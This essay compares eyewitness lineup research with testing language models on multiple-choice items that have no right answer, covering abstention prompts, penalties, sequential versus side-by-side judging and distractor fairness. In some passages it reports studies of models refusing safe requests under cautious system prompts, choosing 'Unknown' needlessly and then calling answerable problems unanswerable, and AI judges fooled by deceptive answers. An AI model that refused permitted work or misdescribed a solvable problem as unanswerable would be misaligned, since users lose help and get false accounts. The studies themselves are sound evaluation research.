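| GPT-5-nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |

Telling the models that there might be no valid option cut invalid picks by between 33% (GPT-4.1-mini) and 71% (Gemini-3.0-Flash), compared with giving them the scoring rule alone. Advising them to abstain when unsure helped much less, and GPT-4.1-mini did worse with that advice. The models may have been sure of their answers, since they had solved these questions three times out of three. If so, advice about being unsure may have seemed not to apply, while the warning about the options described the actual problem.

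The ranking of the models also changes. With only the scoring rule, Gemini-3.0-Flash made more invalid picks than GPT-5-mini, but with the explicit instruction it made fewer. A tester who used only one of these prompts would have reported a ranking that reverses under the other.

Kim and Jung's figures don't include needless abstentions, so we don't know how many the instruction causes. This is worth checking because, in Steblay's averages, the warning that made witnesses reject more culprit-absent lineups also doubled their rejections of lineups that included the culprit.

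### Raising the stakes

Another way to discourage guessing is to make wrong answers expensive. Kim and Jung's penalties of up to two points barely mattered. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, went much further with a test called RiskEval. A right answer earned one point, an abstention nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ as high as 100. A model that believes it has a probability p of being right should answer only if

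p − λ(1 − p) ≥ 0, or equivalently p ≥ λ ÷ (1 + λ).

At the largest penalty, answering requires about 99% confidence, a level that few answers to very hard questions reach. Yet on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of such questions, the models' abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose. Telling the models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues also compared each decision with the one that the model's own stated confidence called for. At penalties of 10 or more, the two matched only 26% of the time for GPT-5-mini and 40% for Gemini 3 Flash. When a simple program made the decisions instead, using the stated confidence and the formula, GPT-5-mini's average score (scaled for the size of the penalty) rose from −0.54 to −0.09. The stated confidence was therefore useful, but it was too high, and all ten models on this benchmark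 still had negative scores with the program's help. They would have scored better by never answering.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the effects of the stakes and the form of the reply separately. The prompt stated a threshold, such as 75%, and told the model to abstain if its probability of being right was lower. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less, when it should have made them abstain more.

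Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was right, so that they didn't have to judge their own chances, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. An abstention rate of 91% can therefore look like prudence when it is mostly a response to the form, and the same may be true of Malpass and Devine's witnesses.

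Larger models do somewhat better. Moon describes an experiment by Adam Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% each would have scored higher by always abstaining. In another experiment, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. RiskEval's flat results therefore don't hold for every model, but a tester can't assume that stating a penalty makes a model adopt the intended criterion.

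Higher stakes don't reliably make people cautious either. In a second staged vandalism, Malpass and Devine let the audience keep believing the crime was real, and armed police officers ran the lineups. Each witness overheard an officer say what would happen to the vandal if someone identified him. In the mild version, he would probably get a talking-to from the dean. Malpass and Devine expected witnesses to choose less often when the punishment was severe, since a mistake would do more harm, but the witnesses chose more often. Perhaps a severe punishment also made the offence seem more serious, and letting the vandal escape seem worse. Only 42 witnesses took part, across eight combinations of conditions, so the finding is not firm, but it is a reason not to assume that severe punishment makes witnesses more cautious.

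### System prompts and refusals

Developers often set a model's caution in a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested how such prompts affect whether models refuse unsafe requests. They wrote eight kinds of prompt, with priorities such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification, and made each kind vague, explicit, or explicit with a default for doubtful cases. They calculated d′ and c for 13 models, counting a refusal as a hit if the request was unsafe and as a false alarm if it was safe.

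Prompts that stressed refusal made all 13 models readier to refuse than prompts that stressed answering, but did not reliably make them better at telling which requests were unsafe. The average criterion (c) was 0.30 when prompts stressed refusal and 0.55 when they stressed answering. Average discriminability (d′) varied less consistently, from 2.25 with prompts about evidence to 2.46 with prompts to answer. The kind of prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in the criterion that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in discriminability.

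The scoring may explain some of the small differences in d′. Answering an unsafe request with a question is not a refusal, so the calculation treats it as compliance. That could lower d′ for prompts that ask for clarification, even if the model detected the danger.

The study also has little data on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models for which evidence would be most useful. They received only 28 to 30 requests under each prompt, compared with 850 for the ten open-weight models, so a single changed reply could move one of their rates by several points. The study tested whether models recognise harmful requests, which is a different task from noticing that a list lacks the right answer. Its results give a tester reason to suspect that a cautious system prompt will mainly shift the criterion on answer-absent items, but only a test with such items can confirm this.

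### Exit options in plain sight

Some psychologists add a "wildcard" to the lineup photographs, a silhouette with a question mark on it that witnesses can point to if the culprit isn't there. Rachel Zajac and Nicola Karageorge tested it with children, who often pick someone from a culprit-absent lineup. The wildcard increased correct rejections and had no effect on accuracy when the culprit was present. They later found fewer false identifications with it even when the innocent suspect looked more like the culprit than the fillers did. Catriona Havard and Amina Memon got similar results with children aged 5 to 11. Two older experiments with "not here" cards found no significant benefit, but they were small.

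The wildcard made little difference for adults in a Canadian experiment. With about 35 undergraduates in each group, 51% correctly rejected a culprit-absent lineup with the wildcard and 46% rejected one without it. Those numbers are compatible with no true difference, but also with a 20-point difference in the wildcard's favour. The comparison was also demanding, because participants without the wildcard had already heard that the culprit might be absent, and their form had a box marked "not here". The wildcard only moved that option from the form into the lineup. Children may benefit from this because pointing at a picture is easier for them than telling an adult that nobody in the lineup is the culprit.

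Giving witnesses more ways to decline doesn't always make them pick someone less often. When Joanna Pozzulo and Rod Lindsay gave children aged 10 to 14 both "I don't know" and "not here" options, the children picked someone more often, whether or not the culprit was present.

Models can also err in the other direction, by choosing "Unknown" when a correct answer is available. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* tested three models on logic problems whose conclusions were all either true or false, then added "Unknown" as a third choice. The models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2% on one set of problems. Adding "Unknown" hardly affected questions with four ordinary options. This was true even on a reasoning test, where the models chose it between 4% and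 7% of the time, so the difference isn't simply between logic and factual recall.

The meaning of the word mattered surprisingly little. When "Triangular" or "Cerulean" replaced "Unknown", the models chose it almost as often. In one reply, the model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". When asked why they had abstained, the models described the problem as objectively unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases, although every problem had an answer.

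It is harder to say how many of these abstentions were needless. Without the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had abstained on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They would get about the same score if they knew the answers to a third of those problems and guessed on the rest. The extra option clearly suppressed some correct answers, but it may also have let the models avoid guessing on many problems they couldn't solve.

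### What the test-taker assumes

Test-takers already have assumptions when they receive an instruction. A witness called in by the police will probably assume that they have a suspect and want her to identify him. Malpass and Devine list some of the resulting pressures: a wish to cooperate, a wish to appear intelligent, and the fear of letting a guilty person go free. The witness is under these pressures when she hears that the culprit "may or may not" be present, and she isn't told how often he is absent.

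A witness may also think that this is her only chance to identify the culprit. Psychologists tested this with 610 participants, each of whom viewed a single person instead of a lineup. They told some participants that they would have more chances if they didn't think this person was the culprit. Those participants identified innocent suspects less often, while the standard warning had no effect on decisions. A tester could similarly tell a model that another list will follow if none of these options fits.

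Models bring assumptions from other tests. Raman and colleagues added "No other option is correct" to lists of answers, a wording they preferred to "None of the above" because the options appeared in random order. This option was correct a quarter of the time. When models saw the options without the question, models without extended reasoning chose it 30% of the time, while reasoning models chose it 56% of the time. The written reasoning suggested that this was because reasoning models more often treated the exercise as a trick question and considered "none of the above" a common answer to trick questions.

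This suspicion had much less influence once the models could read the question. DeepSeek R1 (70B) then chose the exit option on 58% of the questions where that option was correct and on only 6% of the others. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7, so the model leaned towards the ordinary options. Expectations seem to matter most when the test-taker has little else to go on, so they would be a bigger problem on questions a model can't solve than on those it can.

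### Which prompts to compare

A tester can avoid Malpass and Devine's difficulty by varying the warning and the exit option separately, using four prompts: one with neither, one with only the exit option, one with only the warning, and one with both. The tester should run each prompt on the same questions, once with the right answer listed and once without it, to see whether the prompt improves d′ or only shifts c. The instruction to abstain when unsure needs its own test, since Kim and Jung found that it can have a very different effect from a warning about the list.

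When the option to decline is one of the listed answers, another run with an unrelated word in its place would show how much the model is responding to having an extra choice. If the prompt states a penalty for wrong answers, the tester should try at least two penalty sizes and check individual questions as well as how often the model declines overall. A model that declines a question at a low penalty and answers it at a higher one isn't following the scoring rule, even if its overall rate looks sensible.

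The published result should give the exact wording of the instructions and the exit option, any system prompt, the share of questions without a right answer, and whether the model was told that share. A single headline score should come from the prompt that people will actually use. A hospital that plans to ask a model for "the best matching code" needs to know how the model behaves with those words. A lower error rate under a prompt that warns of missing codes helps the hospital only if it is willing to add the warning.

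## Judging options one at a time or side by side

Besides changing the instructions, a tester can change how the options appear. If witnesses go wrong because they compare faces, as Wells's theory of relative judgment holds, the police could show them one face at a time. Rod Lindsay and Wells tried this in 1985.

### The sequential lineup

In an ordinary, or simultaneous, lineup, the witness sees all the faces together. In a sequential lineup, an officer shows her one photograph at a time and asks whether each is the culprit. If she says no, he shows her the next, and she can't go back. If she says yes, the procedure stops. If she says no to all of them, she has rejected the lineup. In the original design, as Gronlund and colleagues describe it, she doesn't know how many photographs there are. If she did, she might feel pressure to pick the last one.

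Lindsay and Wells compared the two formats:

| | All at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications | 58% | 50% |
| False identifications | 43% | 17% |
| Diagnosticity ratio | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| d′, from picks of suspects | 0.38 | 0.95 |

Greater caution alone would have raised the diagnosticity ratio, but d′ also more than doubled. Rescoring this experiment therefore can't support the later case against sequential lineups, which rests on newer data.

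The innocent suspect must have stood out, though. He was picked by 43% of the witnesses, whereas the average member of a six-person lineup would be picked by only 17% even if every witness chose someone. The result may apply mainly to lineups in which an innocent suspect looks a lot like the culprit.

### How the evidence shifted

Meta-analyses in 2001 and 2011, which pooled the results of many experiments, favored the sequential lineup. Both also found that it reduced correct identifications, a drop that Lindsay and Wells had seen but couldn't distinguish from chance. Supporters then relied on the diagnosticity ratio, which was usually higher for sequential lineups. In *A Signal-Detection-Based Diagnostic-Feature Model of Eyewitness Identification*, Wixted and Mickes (2014) objected that caution alone could explain the higher ratio. They pointed out that Wells himself had written in 1984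 that relative judgment could be seen as "a bias to choose someone from the lineup".

According to Wixted and Mickes, the first three studies to compare the formats with ROC curves, from 2012 onwards, all favored the simultaneous lineup. In a reply to critics of ROC analysis, Wixted and Mickes (2015) note that a National Academy of Sciences committee endorsed the method over the diagnosticity ratio in 2014.

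Some experiments found no simultaneous advantage. *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* (Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) lists several, including two from the 2012 paper by Mickes, Flowe and Wixted that began the reversal. It also explains that the stopping rule can distort an ROC curve, because a witness with a low criterion may say yes to an early filler and never reach the culprit.

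Their formulas show how large this effect can be. Suppose culprits' faces seem, on average, two standard deviations more familiar than fillers' faces. Each lineup has six people, and the innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do. The criterion in the table is how familiar a face must seem for a witness to say yes, measured in standard deviations above the average filler.

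| Criterion | Correct, simultaneous | Correct, sequential | False, either format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 64% | 59% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 45% | 15% |

The witnesses have the same memory and the same criterion in both formats, yet they identify fewer culprits in the sequential one. If they relax their criterion in that format, they identify even fewer. A lower ROC curve therefore matters to the police, who lose identifications, but it doesn't prove that faces are harder to recognise when seen one at a time.

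Kaesler and colleagues estimated recognition itself by fitting a separate model of each procedure to data from 22 older studies with 3,871 participants. Discriminability was 0.91 for simultaneous lineups and 0.99 for sequential ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The criterion for choosing someone was clearly stricter in sequential lineups.

They then ran their own experiment, in which 589 people watched a short video of a woman and later looked for her in a six-photograph lineup. When she was present, 71% picked her from a simultaneous lineup and 58% from a sequential one. When she was absent, 57% picked someone else from a simultaneous lineup and 43% from a sequential one. With her absence as the signal and rejecting the lineup as the response, d′ is about 0.9 for the simultaneous lineup and 0.8 for the sequential one. Participants who saw one face at a time rejected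 more lineups whether or not she was present, but were no better at telling when she was missing. Kaesler and colleagues also found little or no difference in eight newer studies, but warn that they could have missed a small advantage for simultaneous lineups.

All of those sequential lineups used the stopping rule. In *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, Wixted and Mickes (2025) say that police usually show every face, whatever the witness has said about the earlier ones. They reanalysed a laboratory study of 6,230 people that also had no stopping rule, and found that the protection for innocent people had disappeared. When the culprit was absent, 42% of participants picked someone from a sequential lineup and 40% from a simultaneous one. When he was present, 56% picked him from a sequential lineup and 64% from a simultaneous one. Estimated d′ was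 1.69 for sequential lineups and 1.96 for simultaneous ones.

Wixted and Mickes also estimated d′ from 348 real lineups in Houston and got 2.03 and 2.93. These figures are less certain than the laboratory result because nobody knew which suspects were guilty, so the estimates depend on a statistical model. The laboratory result and the work of Kaesler and colleagues together suggest that the stopping rule contributed more to witnesses' caution than separate viewing did, although other differences between the studies could also explain the contrast.

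### Why comparison might help

In Wells's theory, comparing faces causes mistakes. Wixted and Mickes argued in 2014 that it can also improve recognition by showing a witness which features to ignore. Suppose a witness remembers a robber as a young white man with an oval face and small eyes. The police will arrest a young white man and fill the rest of the lineup with others. Age and race then can't distinguish a guilty suspect from an innocent one, but a witness who sees a single photograph may still treat them as signs that she has found the robber. If she sees six young white men together, she can tell that age and race won't help and concentrate on the face shape and the eyes.

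Wixted and Mickes put numbers on this. A feature that matches the witness's memory gives an amount of evidence that averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1.25. A feature that doesn't match averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The guilty man matches on all four features and an innocent suspect only on age and race. If the witness simply adds up the evidence, and the features vary independently, the guilty man leads by 2 on average whether or not she counts age and race. Counting them only adds random variation. To get discriminability, divide the lead by the square root of the average of the two variances:

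- All four features: 2 ÷ √[(6.25 + 5.125) ÷ 2] = 0.84
- Face shape and eyes only: 2 ÷ √[(3.125 + 2) ÷ 2] = 1.25

Evidence for this account is mixed. Wixted and Mickes cite an experiment in which people learned to tell very similar faces apart better when they saw them together. *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* attributes the higher ROC curves of simultaneous lineups to this process, but the stopping rule could produce such a difference by itself. The theory also predicts that witnesses should do worst on the first face of a sequential lineup, before they have seen which features the faces share. Kaesler and colleagues cite one study that found this. In their own data, d′ was 1.58 for the first face and 1.98 for the simultaneous lineup, but the difference wasn't significant, and only 28 people had seen the culprit in the first position.

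Showups, in which the police present a suspect without fillers, also test whether separate judgment is safer, because the witness has nobody to compare the suspect with. But in Clark's averages across 15 comparisons, the false identification rate was 18% for showups and 11% for lineups, while the rates of correct identification were nearly equal. Lindsay and Wells had expected showups to cause problems, because showing a witness only one person suggests that he is guilty. Lineups also have an advantage unrelated to memory, since some witnesses who choose wrongly pick a filler instead of the suspect.

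### The case for the sequential lineup

McAdoo and Gronlund's results count against the lucky-guess argument, but defenders of the sequential lineup can still argue that the extra identifications from simultaneous lineups are too often wrong to be worth having. At the 1985 rates, for 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects, simultaneous lineups would produce 8 more correct identifications and 26 more false ones than sequential lineups, so fewer than a quarter of the extra identifications would be correct.

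The rates from Kaesler and colleagues' experiment give about 13 more correct identifications and only 2 more false ones, if wrong picks are spread evenly across the lineup members. The innocent suspect's resemblance to the culprit probably explains much of the contrast. An innocent man who shares the culprit's oval face and small eyes is not protected when the witness learns to concentrate on those features. Kaesler and colleagues estimated that d′ was 0.23 higher for sequential lineups in the eight older studies with a designated innocent suspect, but 0.09 higher for simultaneous lineups in the other 14. This is weak evidence, because the difference between the two groups of studies could easily be due to chance.

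A simultaneous lineup would also become more cautious if police and courts disregarded low-confidence identifications, but a procedure that makes the witness herself cautious doesn't depend on what they do afterwards.

### Asking a model about each option

Asking a model to choose the capital of France from a list resembles a simultaneous lineup, while asking whether Berlin is the capital resembles a showup. A tester can ask about every option this second way, using a new conversation for each.

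*Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types* (2025) turns each question into one true statement and one false one, and gives credit only if the model judges both correctly. This accounts for any bias the model may have towards answering "true". A model that always says "true" scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25%, the same as it would on a four-option multiple-choice question.

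On an answer-absent item, the model must reject every option, so small error rates per option add up. If it accepts each wrong option with probability a, independently of the others, it accepts at least one of n options with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. An error rate of 5% per option leads to a wrong acceptance on 14% of items with three options and 37% of items with nine. To match GPT-5's 10% rate of invalid picks from Kim and Jung's nine-option lists, a model could accept only about 1.2% of wrong options. GPT-4o accepted 27% in the true-or-false test by Wang, Zhao and colleagues.

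Munot compared the two formats directly, using decision models and lists with several right choices. In one format, the model divided its probability among all the choices. In the other, it answered yes or no about each choice separately. For each combination of model, dataset and format, Munot used the probability cut-off that worked best, then counted the lists for which the model selected every right choice and no wrong ones. Models did worse when they judged choices separately in eight of the nine comparisons. Jev's share of perfect selections, for example, fell from 62% to 29% on questions that require facts from two passages. The exception was Liquid AI's d1 on human-rights cases, where the share rose from 48% to 54%.

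One of Munot's examples suggests a reason. The question is whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older, and two of the ten listed passages each give one woman's date of birth. When Munot asked about each passage separately, all three models gave each of these two passages less than a 50% probability of supporting the answer. A tester who used 50% as the cut-off would conclude that the list contained no useful passage. The low scores were reasonable, since neither date answers the question by itself. When Munot asked instead whether each passage answered part of the question, both passages scored above 50% with every model.

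Splitting a list into separate questions can therefore make a model reject right answers as well as wrong ones. It also works only if each option can be right or wrong on its own. "Which of these cities is the largest?" can't be asked about one city at a time, because the answer depends on the other cities in the list.

### One answer or two for an AI judge

Developers often have one language model grade the answers of another. This AI judge can score each answer alone or pick the better of two. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarises earlier findings that judges agree more closely with people when they compare answers, but that the order, length and tone of the answers also sway them more. It also reports that judges are easier to fool with answers written to deceive them when they score each answer alone.

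In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two side by side. The separate scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100. When it compared the answers side by side and could reply "tie", it did so for only 3.9% of the pairs. On 3,662 pairs where the separate scores tied but a reference measure preferred one answer, GPT-5's side-by-side comparison nearly always named a winner and was right 78.5% of the time.

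A judge that rarely declares a tie is poorly suited to noticing when neither answer deserves to win. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two older, small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, had to pick winners between answers of similar quality. When they scored the answers separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. On many questions where the scores were nearly equal, the winner changed when the forced comparison was repeated.

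That is the closest evidence on how judges treat two wrong answers, which may well differ in quality even though neither is acceptable. The judge needs a way to say that both are wrong, and a "tie" option doesn't provide one, because two excellent answers can also tie. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) avoids comparison altogether, arguing that it turns grading into a multiple-choice problem and may hide how well the model can judge.

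Comparison can still be useful in training. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a small judge model trained on single answers and on pairs built from the same material. In the test it graded one answer at a time, and its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 2.5 points higher than after training on single answers alone. Comparison may have helped the model learn which differences mattered, as in Wixted and Mickes's account.

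### Turning an absence into something to check

Sometimes a judge must notice that something is missing. Many doctors use AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI judge with the transcript could find errors in such notes. They built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except that one note in each pair omitted, added or altered a single fact.

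Eight versions of a judge read the whole note and gave an overall verdict. When the error consisted of added or altered content, these judges rated the flawed note below the clean version 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. Different wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt improvement mostly made the judges more or less likely to flag any note, flawed or clean. Two versions flagged more than 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones.

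Fox and colleagues' explanation is that an invented fact gives the judge a sentence to check, while an omission does not. They therefore replaced the open question of whether anything was missing with a list of the facts in the transcript, and the judge checked whether the note contained each one. They did this both as a series of separate steps and in a single prompt.

| Method | Flagged, fact missing | Flagged, clean note | d′ |
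|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall score | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.1 |
| List and check, separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| List and check, one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.2 |

Both list-and-check methods were much better at telling notes with omissions from clean ones. The single prompt caught more omissions mainly because it led the judge to flag notes more readily, and it still missed almost two thirds of them. The figures for clean notes are imprecise because they represent only three and seven false alarms among 112 notes.

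Lists may not be the only remedy. A judge from Google's Gemini family, given an ordinary prompt, flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and 1% to 4% of the clean ones, close to the result for separate steps. This judge reasoned before answering, while the main judge in the eight original versions did not, so the improvement could come from the reasoning or from using a different model.

Separate checks also let errors accumulate again. A cruder method listed about 62 facts per consultation, including many that no real note would record. It flagged any note that didn't fully cover them, which included 98.7% of the clean notes.

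For an answer-absent question, the equivalent is to have the model write down its own answer before it checks the options. This helps only if the model can work out an answer, whereas Fox and colleagues' judge could always take its facts from the transcript.

### Comparing the formats

Judging options one at a time isn't automatically safer than judging them side by side, for witnesses or for models. A tester can find out which format suits a particular model by measuring d′ and the criterion in each, as they would to compare two prompts.

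The tester also needs to decide, before seeing the results, how to score a model that accepts several options. Taking the first accepted option would bring back the sequential lineup's stopping rule and make the result depend on the order. Taking the one with the highest stated probability would bring back comparison. Treating several acceptances as a rejection would make the model look cautious.

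A model could also combine the formats by comparing all the options to find the best one, then judging that option alone against a fixed standard. This would keep any benefit of comparison and give the model one chance to accept a wrong answer instead of nine, but the best wrong option is also the hardest to reject.

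## How the choice of wrong options changes the result

In any test format, one wrong option may be convincing enough to fool the witness or the model, and how convincing it is depends on who chose the options. In 1986, a woman described her attacker as a white man with reddish-blonde, afro-style hair and a full beard. The police suspected Leonard Callace, who had a full beard but straight hair, and put him in a lineup with five men who had only moustaches. She picked Callace, who spent six years in prison before DNA evidence showed that he wasn't the attacker.

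### Fair and unfair lineups

A lineup is fair if the suspect doesn't stand out from the fillers. Police can choose fillers who fit the witness's description of the culprit or who look like the suspect. Either method should have put more bearded fillers in Callace's lineup.

Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016), in *Unfair lineups make witnesses more likely to confuse innocent and guilty suspects*, describe his case and then an experiment with 8,925 people. Each person watched one of four filmed crimes, each committed by a man with a distinctive facial feature, and later saw a six-photograph lineup. In the unfair lineups, only the suspect had such a feature. In the fair ones, the researchers either added a similar feature to every face, blurred that part of every face, or covered it with a black rectangle. People picked the suspect more readily from the unfair lineups and were markedly worse at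 telling guilty suspects from innocent ones.

Wixted and Mickes's theory predicts both results. A witness can ignore a beard that every man in the lineup has. If only the suspect has one, she may treat it as evidence against him, even though an innocent suspect would have it too. A commentary, *Increasing the Similarity of Lineup Fillers to the Suspect*, disputes this reading and argues that similar fillers make lineups more useful without improving memory performance. Similar fillers could do that by drawing some picks away from an innocent suspect. On either account, Callace would have been less likely to be picked if the other men in the lineup had also had beards.

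### When similar fillers backfire

Choosing the fillers who look most like the suspect can lead to what psychologists call the backfire problem. Police can only match fillers to the suspect they have, and he may be innocent. In a 2013 survey, 31% of US police agencies said they chose the most similar fillers they could find.

In 2001, Clark and Tunnicliff illustrated the effect of matching fillers to an innocent suspect, using faces with eight features. Suppose the suspect shares four features with the culprit, which may be why the police suspected him. The police choose fillers who match the suspect on four features, two that he shares with the culprit and two that he doesn't. Each filler has two of the culprit's features, while the suspect has four. All the fillers look like the suspect, but he looks more like the culprit than any of them does.

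Oriet and Fitzgerald (2017), in *The single lineup paradigm*, tested whether similar fillers protect such a suspect. In their most rigorous test, 356 people each watched a video of one man and then saw a lineup. For some of them, the lineup contained a different man who looked similar, with fillers matched either to him or to the man in the video. The table shows how often people picked the suspect.

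| Lineup | Dissimilar fillers | Similar fillers |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit present | 77% | 60% |
| Culprit absent, fillers matched to the innocent suspect | 26% | 21% |
| Culprit absent, fillers matched to the culprit | 35% | 8% |

Similar fillers gave an innocent suspect strong protection only when they resembled the culprit. Police can't arrange that when they have the wrong person, because they don't know what the culprit looks like. Matching fillers to the innocent suspect lowered false identifications by five percentage points, which could be chance. When the suspect was guilty, matching fillers to the suspect lowered correct identifications by 17 points. Many laboratory studies have used the same culprit-matched fillers in lineups with guilty and innocent suspects, so they may have overstated how much similar fillers protect innocent suspects.

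The difference between the two kinds of matching is less certain than it appears in the table. Oriet and Fitzgerald used only three pairs of men, and when they treated each pair as a single observation, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Their "dissimilar" fillers also fitted a basic description of the suspect, so the results don't support using lineups like Callace's.

Colloff, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing the selection of fillers in police lineups*, use a simple calculation to explain why matching fillers to an innocent suspect may achieve nothing. Suppose eyes come in five equally common colours and the culprit's are blue, though the witness didn't mention it. An innocent suspect has a 20% chance of having blue eyes, and so does a filler whose eye colour matches his. If the police instead choose a filler with a different eye colour, he can have blue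 eyes only when the suspect doesn't, which happens 80% of the time. The filler then has one of the four remaining colours, so his overall chance of having blue eyes is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20% again. Matching the filler to the innocent suspect therefore doesn't change how closely the filler resembles the culprit.

In their first experiment, participants identified a guilty suspect 63% of the time when the fillers' similarity to him was low and 58% when it was medium. Participants picked an innocent suspect about 5% of the time in both conditions. The calculation assumes that an innocent suspect shares the unmentioned features only by chance. That's reasonable if police suspect him because of his criminal record, but not if somebody thought he looked like a man in security camera footage. Oriet and Fitzgerald warn that fillers who fit only a basic description may not protect an innocent suspect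 enough in that case.

Unlike the police, a test writer knows the right answer and can write distractors that resemble it. If she then deletes the answer, she is left with something like a lineup whose fillers were matched to the culprit. In real use, lists of options often come from a search tool or an earlier guess, so the wrong options may be wrong in quite different ways.

### Testing a lineup on people who saw nothing

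Psychologists measure a lineup's fairness with mock witnesses, who never saw the crime. They read the real witness's description of the culprit, look at the lineup and try to pick the suspect. If the lineup is fair, they shouldn't be able to identify the suspect from the description alone. *Evaluating Lineups You Or Others Have Created*, a guide from the University of Texas at El Paso, traces the use of mock witnesses to a 1973 study by Doob and Kirshenbaum.

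Malpass (1981), in *Effective Size and Defendant Bias in Eyewitness Identification Lineups*, proposed measuring how many choices a lineup really offers. Fillers whom mock witnesses rarely pick add little to this number, which he called the effective size. A popular later version, by Colin Tredoux, takes each member's share of the picks, p, and calculates:

Effective size = 1 ÷ (sum of p² over all members)

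Suppose 60 mock witnesses choose from six photographs as follows:

| | Suspect | Filler 1 | Filler 2 | Filler 3 | Filler 4 | Filler 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks | 30 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| p | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| p² | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0 |

The squares add up to 0.335, so the effective size is 1 ÷ 0.335, or about 3.0. The lineup has six people but offers about as much choice as a fair lineup of three. If each person had received ten picks, the effective size would be exactly six.

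Effective size doesn't show who stands out. It would still be 3.0 if a filler had received the suspect's 30 picks, but the lineup would then favour the suspect instead of endangering him. Researchers therefore also report the share of mock witnesses who pick the suspect, which is 50% here, compared with the 17% expected by chance. With only 60 mock witnesses, that share has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

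Effective size can also improve the usual estimate of false identifications. *Estimation of eyewitness error rates in fair and biased lineups* (2023) points out that dividing the wrong picks by the number of people in the lineup ignores the fact that some fillers are implausible. If 60% of real witnesses picked someone from the lineup above when the culprit was absent, dividing by six would give a false identification rate of 10%, while dividing by the effective size would give 20%. The true rate could be even higher, because the suspect was the most popular choice.

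Mock witnesses can also detect a bias that the description doesn't explain. In *Assessment of Bias in Police Lineups*, they picked out the suspect in some real police lineups using cues not readily apparent in the description alone. Detailed descriptions produced higher bias scores than brief ones, so a tester who gives mock witnesses only a brief description can miss a serious bias.

### Answering without the question

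The closest equivalent of the mock-witness test for a multiple-choice question is to show a model only the options and ask it to pick the right answer. If the distractors are good, the model should do no better than chance. The comparison is inexact because mock witnesses have a description of the culprit, while the model has only its general knowledge.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this with 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option is "perform various everyday transactions". Anyone who knows the civil code can recognise the right answer without seeing the question.

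Claude Haiku 4.5 saw each set of options in eight random orders, without the question, and picked the right option 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. It was right all eight times on 1,419 questions; by chance, we would expect fewer than one such question. Ovcharov then removed the questions Haiku had answered correctly at least five times out of eight, along with a few that had too many unreadable replies. He gave the options from the remaining 8,128 questions to other models, again without the questions.

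A model can beat chance just by preferring the letter that is most often correct, so Ovcharov also calculated what each model's choice of letters would earn by itself:

| Model | Right, question hidden | Expected from choice of letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% |

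Llama chose A for 92% of the questions, which explains nearly all of its apparent success. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to something in the options that Haiku did not detect. A list that appears fair when tested with one model can therefore be unfair when used with a stronger one, and Ovcharov advises filtering with several models from different companies.

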